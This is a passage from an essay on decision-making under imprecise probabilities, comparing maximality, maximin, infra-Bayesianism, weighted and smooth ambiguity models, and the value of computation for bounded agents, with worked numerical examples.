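whatever q is, and A is worth exactly 5. If the agent had put M itself into the set, A would have been worth anything from 0 to 10.

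### One risk divided in three ways

Kaarel had raised a related point earlier, in a comment on Bates's essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. Bates gave a best estimate of 1.6% for the risk that AI systems beyond human control cause a catastrophe, but the essay's main claim was about the spread around this estimate. Bates combined many people's answers about the separate steps of an argument for the risk and concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

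Kaarel doubted that this way of dividing up possible worlds helps anyone decide what to do. One person might be certain that humanity's survival depends on the toss of a coin. Another might think it equally likely that the technical problem is easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or hard, with a 1% chance. Both would answer 50% in a survey, so one can't tell from the survey how far the spread reflects facts about the world that a planner should treat separately. The mathematics doesn't determine how to divide the worlds either. If a coin lands heads in half of all possible worlds, one can divide them into a half where heads is certain and a half where it is impossible, or into two halves that each give heads a probability of 50%.

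Another commenter divided a 10% risk in three different ways. In each version, an agent gets one of two urns and then draws a ball from it, and the ball may be dangerous. The last two columns of the table show the risk that remains after each of two simple actions. One guarantees that the agent gets the safer urn. The other doesn't affect which urn the agent gets but halves the odds of danger (the chance of danger divided by the chance of safety) in that urn.

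| How the 10% divides | Remaining risk if the agent secures the safer urn | Remaining risk if it halves the odds in whichever urn it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Even chances of 9.9% and 10.1% | 9.9% | 5.3% |
| Even chances of 1% and 19% | 1% | 5.5% |
| 90% chance of 0.1%, 10% chance of 99.1% | 0.1% | 9.9% |

The commenter thought that action would seem least worthwhile in the third version, because the urn nearly determines the outcome. That is right if the agent can influence only the second draw. If it can influence the first, it can achieve the most in the third version. We can therefore learn from a division only if we know what the agent can change. The commenter recommended dividing the risk over things the agent can't control, working out what an action would achieve in each part, and averaging the results.

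A division can also be useful because the agent can find out which case holds. A defender of the essay gave the example of a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire, where the true figure is 50% if a bad electrician did the wiring and 1% if not. The owner should rewire the house in the first case and do nothing in the second, so it is worth asking who did the wiring. An agent with one distribution can represent all of this as a joint distribution over who did the wiring and whether there is a fire. Kaarel thinks talk about probabilities of probabilities makes sense only when it can be translated this way.

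For these purposes, the division is a step in a calculation that ends with an average. An agent with a credal set skips the averaging, so the division affects its choice. Suppose a precaution costs 5 and prevents a loss of 100. At a risk of 10%, the expected loss without it is 10, so an agent with a single distribution should take it in all three versions. If an agent instead puts its uncertainty about the urn into a credal set, the expected loss without the precaution is 9.9–10.1 in the first version, 1–19 in the second and 0.1–99.1 in the third. Maximality then requires the precaution in the first version but permits going without it in the other two.

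An agent that knows the chances of getting each urn has no reason to discard them. But a forecaster who reports a 10% risk usually doesn't mention any urns, so anyone who applies maximality to the forecast has to decide which uncertainty goes into the set. Putting in whatever the agent can't control would not settle the original example. The agent controls neither the merger nor the election, and if both go into the set, maximality permits all three options.

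### Guarding against only part of the uncertainty

Soares (2014), in *Knightian uncertainty*, made the division central to his argument against maximin expected utility. Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty to which an agent supposedly can't attach probabilities. Under the rule Soares had in mind, an agent assumes the worst case for this uncertainty and averages over the rest. He tested the rule with a game in which an agent faces one of two boxes, doesn't know which, and has to open drawer A or drawer B.

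| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (worth $3 on average) | $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (worth $5 on average) | $10 |

The agent treats the choice of box as Knightian uncertainty and the lotteries as ordinary gambles. Drawer A's lowest expected value is then $3 and drawer B's is $2, so maximin picks A, and the agent loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. Soares expects that most people would open B. An agent that thought the boxes equally likely would also open B, since B would then be worth $6 on average and A $4. A is the better choice only if the agent is more than 5/6 sure that it faces box 1.

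The opposite division reverses maximin's choice. If the agent averages over the boxes and puts the lottery results into the set, drawer A's lowest expectation is a loss of $1,000 while drawer B is still worth $6, so maximin picks B. It also picks B if both kinds of uncertainty go into the set. Maximin considers the worst case only for the uncertainty in the set and averages over the rest, so it does not guarantee that the agent does well in the overall worst case.

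Putting both unknowns into the set works for M and E but is not a general solution. Soares argues that no agent in a realistic situation can put all its uncertainty into the set, because there is always some chance that the world is far worse than the agent supposes, perhaps because the laws of physics are not what they seem. Every option then has a catastrophic worst case, so maximin can give guidance only if some of the uncertainty is left out of the set, and Soares sees no principled way to choose which part. Kaarel makes the same complaint about maximin. Maximality has a similar problem, because it permits almost every option if the set is wide enough.

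In another of Soares's examples, a tennis match has finished, and the agent knows that one player was far better than the other but not which one, or who won. It reasons that its probability that Anabel, one of the players, won should be either 0 or 1. Under maximin it would refuse a bet on either player even at odds of a billion to one, because each bet might be certain to lose. Before the match, the same agent might have said that Anabel's chance was either 1% or 99%, allowing for an upset. The lowest expected value of a $1 bet on her at those odds would then have been about $10 million. The agent has learned nothing new about the players or the result, but it has moved the possibility of an upset from inside the distributions into the set.

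A defender of maximin can reply that the game of drawers seems reckless because losing $1,000 hurts, whereas the calculation treats dollars as utility. If dollars did measure utility, an agent that knew it faced box 1 should open drawer A, whether or not it used credal sets. Soares thinks that caution belongs in the utilities, so the frequent losses don't count against maximin in particular. A more serious objection is that maximin's choice depends on whether the box or the lottery goes into the set. Maximality permits both drawers either way, so it is less sensitive than maximin here, but it also gives the agent no guidance.

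### Known and unknown probabilities

The traditional basis for a division is the distinction between risk, where an agent knows the probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty. *Risk and uncertainty* calls this a false dichotomy. Separating the two completely would require some probabilities that we know with certainty, or some about which we know nothing, and the essay argues that there are neither.

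We can't be certain even of the chance that a supposedly fair die shows a six, the usual example of a known probability. Someone may have swapped the die, wear may have made one face more likely, or the thrower may know how to influence the result. And anyone would think a new virus more likely to kill between zero and a million people than over a trillion, which is more people than exist, even though new viruses and military interventions are the usual examples of unknown probabilities, supposedly too unusual to compare with anything else. The essay acknowledges that these examples don't prove its premises, and it presents the premise that we always know something with less confidence than the premise that we are never certain. It concludes that cases fall along a continuum from very good grounds for a probability to very poor ones.

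A division can still be useful even if some cases fall in between. But an agent could also form a credal set without dividing uncertainty into two kinds, by giving every unknown a range that is narrow where its evidence is good and wide where it is poor. In the original example, suppose M's probability ranges from 0.48 to 0.52 and E's from 0.3 to 0.7. A is then worth between 4.8 and 5.2 and B between 2.7 and 6.3, so maximality permits A and B. If M has the wide range and E the narrow one, A is worth between 3 and 7, B is never worth more than 4.68, and maximality permits A and C. The agent reached the same verdicts earlier by putting only one unknown into the set. It must now decide how wide each range should be instead of which unknowns go into the set, and the verdict is just as sensitive to that decision.

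*Risk and uncertainty* quotes the philosopher Dominic Roser, who finds a similar difficulty in the version of maximin that ranks policies by their worst possible consequence without using probabilities. Almost any climate policy could conceivably end in human extinction, so supporters of the rule consider only realistic consequences. But calling a consequence realistic means judging that it isn't too improbable. The rule therefore uses probability judgments to decide which consequences count, then ignores any other probability judgments the same evidence supports. An agent that builds a credal set has a similar problem, because it must judge which distributions are plausible enough to include. If it can do that, a critic may ask why it can't also give the included distributions different weights.

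Roser also considers a rule that avoids unknown probabilities, and tests it with a variant of Ellsberg's urns. An agent can draw a ticket from an urn where 1% of the tickets win or from one where the winning share is unknown. The rule selects the first urn, as maximin does if the unknown share can be anything from 0 to 100%. Few people find that obviously right. The choice also depends on treating the 1% as known, although the tickets might have been miscounted.

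### Whether a single distribution avoids the problem

Defenders of credal sets can reply that a single distribution is a modelling choice too. A comes first in the original example only because the agent gave M a probability of 0.5. With 0.46, A would have been worth 4.6 and C would have come first. If the evidence doesn't favor 0.5 over 0.46, the theory of precise probabilities doesn't determine the verdict either.

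The choice matters even more when an agent knows very little. An agent with no idea how large a risk is might treat each tenfold range of probabilities from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average probability of about 0.43%. If the scale starts at 10⁻¹⁰ instead, the average is about 4.3%. If every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, it is 50%. All three could be seen as attempts to express ignorance, but they would support very different precautions.

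DiGiovanni uses the same kind of dependence against people who want to average a credal set into a single number. For example, suppose a plan needs two independent steps to succeed, each with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9. The plan's chance of success lies between 0.25 and 0.81, with a midpoint of 0.53. But an agent that takes the midpoint for each step and multiplies gets 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If the plan pays 100 when it succeeds and a safe alternative pays 51, an agent would choose the plan using the first method and the safe alternative using the second.

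This reply shows that precise agents also make choices their theory doesn't settle, but it doesn't remove the objection. Once a precise agent has chosen its distribution, it can group the unknowns however it likes without changing the verdict. An agent that averages over some unknowns and puts the others into the set must choose weights for the first group, as a precise agent does, and must also choose which unknowns go in each group. It can avoid choosing weights by putting everything into the set, but then it may get no guidance.

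DiGiovanni answers charges of arbitrariness mainly by distinguishing two kinds. He says we form beliefs using principles such as fitting the evidence, preferring simpler hypotheses and deferring to people who know more. Epistemic arbitrariness means making choices those principles don't support. Formalisation arbitrariness arises when we describe a vague belief with an exact mathematical object. He thinks a credal set with sharp endpoints involves only the second kind, whereas a single number often involves both, because choosing it means favoring one way of weighing the evidence for no reason.

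This is a good answer to the complaint about endpoints. There is no principled reason to start M's range at 0.44 rather than 0.45, but neither figure misrepresents the agent's beliefs much, and in the example both give the same verdict. In other cases, a small change in the endpoints can change the verdict. If M and E both have ranges of 0.48–0.52, maximality permits only A, but if both have ranges of 0.46–0.54, it permits all three options. An agent whose vague beliefs fit both ranges therefore has no definite verdict.

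The same answer doesn't excuse an arbitrary division, because moving E out of the set changes what the agent believes about E, not just how it writes the belief down. If the evidence about M and E is equally thin, averaging over one and not the other is epistemically arbitrary by DiGiovanni's own standard. His distinction therefore rules out some divisions, and it suggests that an unknown belongs in the set if and only if the agent's evidence and principles don't fix its probability. If E is the toss of a fair coin and M is the success of an untried technology, the agent should average over E and put M into the set, and maximality then permits A and C. If both are untried technologies, both go into the set and maximality permits all three options. The objection is correct that maximality itself doesn't constrain the division, but it would be too strong to claim that nothing could.

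The principle helps less in intermediate cases. A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay agreed that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, supports confidence that the sun will rise tomorrow more solidly than intuition supports a particular way of weighing many considerations. But the commenter thought the difference was one of degree, because in both cases we rely on intuitions in situations only partly like those where they have worked before. The commenter saw no non-arbitrary standard for deciding when such support is so weak that an agent should suspend judgment.

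DiGiovanni replied that the weight we give to different principles has always been fuzzy, and that this is no argument for precise numbers. He favors ranges that are narrower when the evidence is weightier. Critics can accept this and still point out that the fuzziness affects the verdict, because in the original example the relative widths of the two ranges determine whether B or C is permissible.

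An agent that uses a credal set because its computing power is limited can't simply adopt DiGiovanni's principle. The principle sorts unknowns by how well the evidence supports a probability for them, which may have little to do with how hard that probability is to compute.

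## Whether computational limits can settle the division

A bounded agent that wants to save computation by using a credal set needs a principle, based on what it can compute, for deciding which unknowns to average over and which to put into the set. It could average over those whose chances it knows, those it has finished calculating, or those it can model.

To answer the objection, a principle has to pass three tests:

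- It fixes one division, so that two agents with the same evidence and the same limits divide their uncertainty in the same way.
- The division survives a change of description or a little more thought.
- It gives the agent a reason to assume the worst about the unknowns in the set, or to permit several options because of them, instead of averaging over them with rough weights.

### Averaging over known chances

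The standard example is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version with 300 balls, of which 100 are red and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportion. An agent wins £1,000 if it bets on the right colour. It first chooses between red and green, then between "red or blue" and "green or blue".

| Bet | Probability of winning |
|---|---|
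| Red | 1/3 |
| Green | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or blue | 1/3 to 1 |
| Green or blue | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than green, and on "green or blue" than "red or blue". No single probability distribution fits both preferences. The first implies that red is more likely than green, and the second implies the opposite, since blue wins either way. Maximin produces both preferences if the set of distributions contains every possible mixture of green and blue. Maximality permits either bet in each pair, so it allows the common choices but doesn't require them.

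The agent here averages over the draw, whose chances are known, and uses a credal set to represent its uncertainty about the urn's contents. This principle fixes the credal set as all distributions that agree with the known chances. Its results also depend fairly little on how the agent describes events. In the earlier example with two switches, the fair switch has a known chance, so the switches match with probability ½ under any description.

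As before, the difficulty is deciding which chances count as known. Spohn (2017), in *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory*, notes that the economist Frank Knight admitted that we often have only estimates of objective probabilities. An agent that averages over estimates must decide how good an estimate has to be.

Schwarz suggests that a preference for known chances may save computation. An agent that knows the chance of red can adopt it as its probability, whereas working out a probability for green may take more effort. If the agent can quickly see that the two bets are worth about the same, it can choose the one with the known chance and avoid that effort.

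But this agent doesn't need a credal set, because it maximises expected utility with extra utility attached to winning a bet with known chances. If the extra utility is there to save effort, it should be small. Suppose only 50 balls are red and the other 250 are green or blue. An agent that treats green and blue alike gives green a probability of 5/12 and red 1/6, so it gives up £250 on average by betting on red. Maximin still picks red, because the urn may contain no green balls.

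Known chances aren't always easy to compute either. In the earlier encoding of a logical formula, the chance that the formula is true follows from the known chances of fair coins, but calculating it is NP-hard. The probability of green is quick to estimate, because the agent has no reason to favour green over blue. A bounded agent that sorted unknowns by how much effort they take to compute might therefore average over the urn's contents and put the formula into the set, the reverse of what this principle recommends.

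Soares, posting as So8res, offers another explanation of the common choices that is consistent with maximizing expected utility. Whoever offers a bet on green may have filled the urn and left out the green balls. If the same person then brings a second urn and offers a bet on "red or blue", they may have left out the blue ones. An agent that suspects this should bet on red the first time and on "green or blue" the second. Soares accepts that such explanations don't account for all aversion to unknown chances, but he regards the rest as a human bias.

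Knight's distinction between known and unknown chances doesn't justify assuming the worst. Spohn tends to read Knight as holding that even uncertainty without known chances obeys the ordinary laws of probability, though he finds Knight's text unclear. Ellsberg observed that Knight had considered the same urn example, and criticised him for reasoning about it in terms of probabilities. One can therefore separate known from unknown chances and still average over both.

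### Averaging over what the agent has computed

A bounded agent could instead divide its uncertainty according to how far it has calculated. For example, if it merges two states with failure chances of 0.2 and 0.3, it has an interval from 0.2 to 0.3 where the full model would have given an exact figure. It could average over what it has worked out and treat the interval as part of a credal set.

Computational limits don't fix one division, because the result depends on where the agent starts. Suppose an option has payoffs of 10, 0, 6 and 4 in four equally likely states. The agent knows that payoffs lie between 0 and 10, has time to evaluate only two states, and can take a sure payment of 6.2 instead.

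| States evaluated | Contribution so far | Range for the option | Maximality permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that pay 10 and 6 | 4 | 4–9 | Both |
| Those that pay 0 and 4 | 1 | 1–6 | Only the sure payment |

The option is worth 5, so the sure payment is better. An agent that evaluates the two good states first may take the option anyway, although its beliefs, payoffs and time limit are the same in both rows.

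Averaging doesn't remove this dependence. An agent that guesses 5 for each payoff it hasn't seen values the option at 6.5 in one row and 3.5 in the other. The problem isn't specific to credal sets, since any agent that stops early will sometimes get a different answer from one that looked elsewhere first. But it means that the missing principle can't be based on the agent's progress. The division also changes as the agent evaluates more states, because each one narrows the range.

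More computation cannot always close the gap between the upper and lower bounds that an agent can prove on an option's expected utility. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, gives weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Nobody can compute its results exactly, because no general method can tell which programs eventually stop. An agent that used it might never make the bounds meet, however long it worked. But the bounds at any moment would still depend on which proofs the agent had looked for.

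An agent that can't finish a calculation has no reason to assume the worst either, because running out of time doesn't make the remaining payoffs low. Caution makes sense if an opponent chose the problem, as the bookmaker does in Lingamneni's example, or if the agent needs a guarantee. Otherwise the agent can assign probabilities to the results of unfinished calculations, as a method called logical induction does for unproved mathematical statements. A permissive rule has even less support here, because the agent's beliefs already imply that the option is worth 5.

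### Averaging over what the agent can model

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for artificial agents that learn from experience. The agent uses a set of probability distributions to represent whatever its models leave out. On episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Kosoy described the theory as a way to analyse learning algorithms when one can't assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment.

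A standard Bayesian learner has a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a complete probabilistic description of its environment. If one of them is true, we expect the learner to eventually act as if it had known this from the start. Appel and Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, point out that none of the hypotheses can be true if describing the environment exactly takes more computation than the learner can perform. This is always the case in the real world, which contains the learner itself and may contain more complex agents.

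A missing hypothesis can do a lot of harm. Suppose two switches can each be up or down, and an agent has considered every arrangement except both up. If it sees one switch up, it becomes certain that the other is down. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a subtler problem in games between learners. Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. The strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it, so if Alice uses that strategy, Bob's assumption is false.

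Kosoy and Appel let a hypothesis describe only part of the environment. If an agent observes a long sequence of zeros and ones, one hypothesis might be that every other digit is 0. The agent represents this hypothesis by the set of all probability distributions under which it is true, and needs no probabilities for the remaining digits. The set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. The agent only has to assume that the environment has some simple properties worth exploiting, not that the whole environment is simple.

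The agent evaluates a policy as follows.

1. For each hypothesis, it finds the policy's lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set.
2. It multiplies this figure by the probability it gives the hypothesis.
3. It adds up the results and chooses the policy with the highest total.

The agent therefore averages over hypotheses and assumes the worst within each one. Kosoy and Appel call whatever selects the worst case "Murphy".

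### Updating without abandoning the plan

An agent that uses maximin can make a good plan and then abandon it when it gets new information. Kosoy and Appel give an example in which an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in, and has no probabilities for them. In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side that landed up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

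The agent should say "tails" when the coin lands tails, because this helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. The table shows what its answer to heads is worth, assuming that it can't randomise.

| Answer when the coin lands heads | COPY, after heads | REVERSE HEADS, after heads | COPY, before the toss | REVERSE HEADS, before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
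| "Tails" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Before the toss, planning to say "tails" guarantees 0.5, while planning to say "heads" guarantees only 0.25. But if the agent sees heads and considers only the rewards still available, both answers have a lowest value of 0, so the agent has no reason to follow its plan.

Kosoy and Appel solve this by keeping track of what the agent would have earned if the coin had landed tails. Those earnings contribute 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Adding this contribution to half of each reward after heads gives the figures for the whole plan, so the agent still says "tails". They also don't rescale each distribution's probabilities to sum to 1 after an observation, so a distribution that made the observation unlikely has less influence on later choices.

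This resembles the earlier proposal that an agent should remember the options it has turned down. It makes the agent's choices consistent over time, but the agent has to store more, including values for events that never happened.

### What the regret bounds guarantee

Researchers judge these agents by how well they learn. Kosoy introduced one test in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), and later work renamed the problem "robust bandits". The learner knows a list of hypotheses but not which is true. In each round:

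1. The learner picks an option.
2. An adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that option.
3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from this distribution and gets the corresponding reward.

Let V be the highest expected reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis. The learner's regret over T rounds is

T × V − its expected total reward

Kosoy and Pathak report that the 2024 paper gives a learner whose regret grows in proportion to √T on a large class of these problems. If the regret were exactly √T, the learner would fall short of V by an average of 0.1 per round over 100 rounds and 0.01 per round over 10,000. In 2025, Appel and Kosoy extended such bounds to problems with more structured observations, including some in which an agent moves among a finite number of states.

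The bound compares the learner's reward with what it could have guaranteed, which may be much less than what it could have received. Suppose one option gives a reward of exactly 0.5 and, under the true hypothesis, the other's average reward could be anything from 0.4 to 0.9. V is then 0.5. A learner that always takes the first option has no regret, even if the other would have given 0.9 in every round.

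*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a critical assessment from early 2023, concludes that the general guarantees then available were "pretty weak", but considers it plausible that the theory brings the problem closer to a solution. The later bandit results are more definite but cover a narrower range of problems.

### Learning quickly and computing quickly

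A regret bound limits how much reward an agent loses while learning, but not how long it takes to calculate each choice. Kosoy and Pathak say that the 2024 paper gave no computational guarantees and that the 2025 work doesn't address computational efficiency.

They found a polynomial-time learner for one special case. The options and outcomes are points in solid balls of any dimension, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations restricting each option's average outcome. The learner keeps a region of combinations of option and average outcome that it currently treats as possible. It picks the option with the best worst case in this region and tries it repeatedly. If the average outcome falls outside the region, the learner enlarges the region and chooses again.

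The region starts small, so its worst cases may look better than they really are. The learner is therefore optimistic about what Murphy can do until experience corrects it. A simple version, which tries each option for a fixed number of rounds, has regret of roughly T^(2/3). A version that moves on as soon as the evidence is clear reduces this to roughly √T. Over a million rounds, regret would be about 10,000 for the first version and 1,000 for the second, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

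Kosoy and Pathak also prove that small changes make the problem NP-hard:

- The outcomes come from a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions) instead of a ball.
- The options come from a shape with many flat faces instead of a ball.
- The equations multiply three quantities together instead of two.

In each of these cases, finding the option with the best worst case is NP-hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. One can also construct a problem in which this step is easy but learning is still hard.

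Kosoy and Pathak count a learner as efficient only if its total regret over T rounds grows no faster than T raised to some fixed power below 1. Without this condition, a slow learner could qualify by putting off its calculations until so many rounds have passed that its running time looks small in comparison. Its average regret might still shrink to zero, but extremely slowly.

An agent that adopts infra-Bayesianism because its environment is too complex to model may find the worst-case calculation too hard as well. The theory lets the agent assume less about the world, but it does not necessarily reduce the computation needed to make a decision.

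### When every action could end in disaster

An agent that can't model part of the world may be unable to rule out disaster, whatever it does. A commenter on Kosoy and Appel's introduction imagined a gambler in a room where a meteor might smash through the ceiling at any moment. If the gambler assumes the worst about the meteor, it may spend its time saying goodbye.

One reply was that a hypothesis makes no difference if it gives every action the same value. If the meteor would leave nothing worth doing, the gambler can ignore it. The commenter objected that some actions might still be worth a little. Whether the gambler can ignore the meteor in that case depends on having a probability for the meteor hypothesis, as these invented values show.

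| Action | Ordinary game | Meteor | Lowest value | Average with 95% on the ordinary game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Say goodbye | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0525 |

If a single hypothesis covers both cases, the gambler should say goodbye under maximin. If the gambler assigns 95% probability to a hypothesis that excludes the meteor and 5% to one in which anything could happen, it should gamble. A hypothesis can also cap the chance of a meteor, for example at one in a million each day, and the gambler may come to rely on that hypothesis after many uneventful days.

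This is a good reply to the objection that the theory makes every action look catastrophic. But it relies on the agent averaging over hypotheses, so the agent has to decide which possibilities to treat as separate hypotheses and how much weight to give each.

An agent's limits don't determine that decision. Suppose a bet pays 1 with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, and the alternative is a sure 0.55. If the agent treats the whole range as one hypothesis, the bet's lowest value is 0.5 and the agent takes the sure payment. If it uses two equally likely hypotheses, one for 0.5–0.7 and one for 0.7–0.9, the bet is worth

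½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.6

and the agent takes the bet. Both versions cover the same possibilities, and a very modest memory can hold either. The agent adds a judgment when it splits the range, but nothing about its computing power tells it whether to make that judgment.

This proposal does better on the other tests. A little more thought won't give an agent a complete model of a world that contains it, so some uncertainty will always be left to the set, though how much may change as the agent's models improve. The agent also has a reason to assume the worst, because if the true environment satisfies a hypothesis, the corresponding lower expectation is a guarantee, while an average over invented weights wouldn't be. But this supports maximin rather than maximality, since maximality can permit an option with a very low worst case.

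### Soares's bounded Bayesian

Soares thinks a bounded agent needs no special rule for Knightian uncertainty. In his view, the term covers several ordinary limits on what an agent knows, such as failing to think of the right hypothesis or being unable to turn a vague feeling into an exact number. An agent with these limits can still make its best estimate.

He uses the example of whether there will be a cure for Alzheimer's disease in 70 years. Something nobody has thought of could easily upset the forecast. But the agent can ask whether such surprises would, on average, make a cure more or less likely. Suppose it gives a cure a 50% chance if events follow one of the courses it has considered, and a 70% chance if they don't, and thinks there is a 20% chance that they don't. Its probability is then

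0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54

If an agent has no idea whether surprises would raise or lower its probability estimate, it can stay at 50%. It also has good reason to look for new hypotheses and to delay decisions that can wait.

Soares addresses the inability to give exact numbers by imagining that the world's survival depends on naming the minute before which a particular Tyrannosaurus was as likely as not to have been born. Any answer would be absurdly precise, but refusing to answer would be worse.

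Spohn agrees that Knightian uncertainty isn't a special kind of uncertainty, but he thinks degrees of uncertainty may need models other than probability. The lack of a sharp boundary between risk and uncertainty therefore doesn't by itself show that a single probability distribution is enough.

Soares's approach avoids the objection about dividing uncertainty, because the agent averages over all of it. The figures of 20% and 70% may have little basis, but the agent needs similar estimates to decide whether further thought is worthwhile. The approach is less safe when the agent can't model something that responds to its choices. Suppose an opponent hides a coin in one hand and can predict the agent's guess. An agent that gives each hand an even chance sees no harm in always guessing left, and would then lose every time. Under maximin it would guess at random, which wins half the time if the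 opponent can't predict the randomiser.

A bounded Bayesian can get the same protection from the crude hypothesis that its opponent can predict it, without knowing how. If it gives this hypothesis a 10% chance, a fixed guess wins with probability 0.45 and a random guess with probability 0.5. Maximin helps more only if the agent never considers this hypothesis.

### Giving the distributions weights

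Some theorists keep the set but weight its members unequally. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung give each distribution a weight between 0 and 1, the highest being 1. The agent multiplies its regret under each distribution by that distribution's weight, and picks the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest. After an observation, it multiplies each weight by the probability its distribution gave the observation, then rescales the weights so that the highest is again 1.

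Suppose an urn of 100 balls contains either 80 green balls or 20, and both possibilities start with a weight of 1. The agent can take 4 for sure or a bet that pays 10 if the next ball is green. The bet is worth 8 in the first case and 2 in the second. The agent's regret could be as high as 4 if it refuses the bet but only 2 if it accepts, so it accepts. Now someone draws a ball that isn't green and puts it back. The weight of the 80-green case falls to 0.25, so the weighted regret from refusing is only 1, and the agent takes the sure 4. Under ordinary minimax regret, the agent would still take the bet, because both distributions remain in the set.

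The weights also help with Schwarz's urn of two balls, where drawing white balls never changed the agent's set. If the weights start equal, the distribution that makes the other ball certainly red has a weight of only 1/1,024 after ten white draws.

But the agent still has to choose the starting weights. If it had given the 80-ball case an initial weight of 0.4, the weighted regret from refusing the bet would have been 1.6, and it would have taken the sure payment before seeing any draw. One advantage of these weights over probabilities is that listing the same distribution twice makes no difference, because the rule considers only the largest weighted regret. The agent must still decide which unknowns to average over inside each distribution.

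In 2005, the economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed the smooth ambiguity model, which uses weights μ(p) that sum to 1. The agent calculates an option's expected utility under each distribution, applies a function φ to the result, and averages:

V(X) = the sum, over all p in K, of μ(p) × φ(EU(X, p))

If φ is a straight line, this ranks the options by their expected utility under a single averaged distribution. If φ rises more slowly at higher values, the agent dislikes options whose expected utility varies across the set. The more sharply φ bends, the closer the agent's choices come to maximin.

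In Ellsberg's urn, suppose the 200 other balls are either all blue or all green, with each possibility given a weight of ½. Let winning have a utility of 1, and let φ be the square root function.

| Bet | Expected utility if the others are blue | Expected utility if the others are green | Smooth value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.577 |
| Green | 0 | 2/3 | 0.408 |
| Red or blue | 1 | 1/3 | 0.789 |
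| Green or blue | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.816 |

The model reproduces the common choices without considering only the worst case. The agent values the bet on green as much as a bet with a known 1/6 chance of winning. Under maximin, it would prefer a bet with any known chance above zero to the bet on green. The model also partly addresses the objection that one implausible distribution can change what maximality permits, because a distribution with a weight of 0.01 has little effect unless the options are nearly tied.

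None of this saves an agent computation. The agent has to choose weights, as an agent with a single distribution does, and also a function φ. It then evaluates each option under many distributions, while the other agent could average them first and evaluate the option once. The shape of φ expresses a dislike of ambiguity, which an agent with unlimited computing power could also have. Both models also usually select one option, so they don't support a permissive rule.

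The smooth model still depends on how the agent divides its uncertainty. Suppose someone has already drawn the ball but hidden it, and the agent uses one distribution for each colour the ball might be, each with a weight of 1/3. Every bet then has an expected utility of 0 or 1 under each distribution. Bets on red and green both get a smooth value of 1/3, so the preference for red disappears, although the agent's knowledge of the urn hasn't changed.

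## Keeping single estimates and counting the cost of thinking

Weighting the distributions in a credal set gives an agent more guidance than maximality does, but it takes more work. The main alternative to credal sets, as a response to limited computation, is for the agent to keep one estimate for each quantity it cares about and take the option with the highest estimate. The agent treats further thinking as an act that uses up computation. If more thinking isn't worth the computation, stopping early maximises expected utility, as it did for the agent that set an aspiration level.

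### The value of a computation

Thinking about a decision helps an agent only if it might change what the agent does. The value of a computation is therefore the expected improvement in the agent's choice, minus the computation's cost.

Suppose the agent estimates that A is worth 5 and B is worth 4, and that an hour's thought has a 10% chance of showing that B is worth 9. In that case the agent switches to B and gains 4. Otherwise it takes A, as it would have done without thinking. The expected gain is

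0.1 × (9 − 5) = 0.4

so the agent should think only if the hour costs less than 0.4. The estimate of 4 for B already allows for the 10% chance, so if the hour brings no good news about B, the estimate falls to about 3.4.

An hour of thinking that could only show that A is worth more than 5 has no value, because the agent was going to take A anyway. The value also depends on the stakes, so if every payoff were ten times as large, an hour worth 0.4 would be worth 4. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that designers of artificial agents often add a "meta-decision process" that chooses how precisely to calculate, so that the system puts in more effort when more is at stake.

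This approach explains why an agent might pick at random between two close options, but closeness alone doesn't justify doing so. Suppose the agent's uncertainty about the difference between two options follows a bell curve, and thinking would reveal the exact difference. The table shows what thinking is worth before subtracting its cost.

| Gap between the two estimates | Standard deviation of 0.1 | Standard deviation of 1 |
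|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.399 |
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.351 |
| 0.5 | less than 0.001 | 0.198 |
| 1 | less than 0.001 | 0.083 |
| 2 | less than 0.001 | 0.008 |

Thinking is worth most when the estimates are equal, because even a small discovery then changes the choice. But if the estimates are close, the agent should toss a coin when thinking would hardly change them or would take too much time or effort. For someone who finds a Fabergé egg and a wedding album hard to compare, thinking may change the estimates a lot, and then a coin toss makes sense only if thinking would take too much time or effort.

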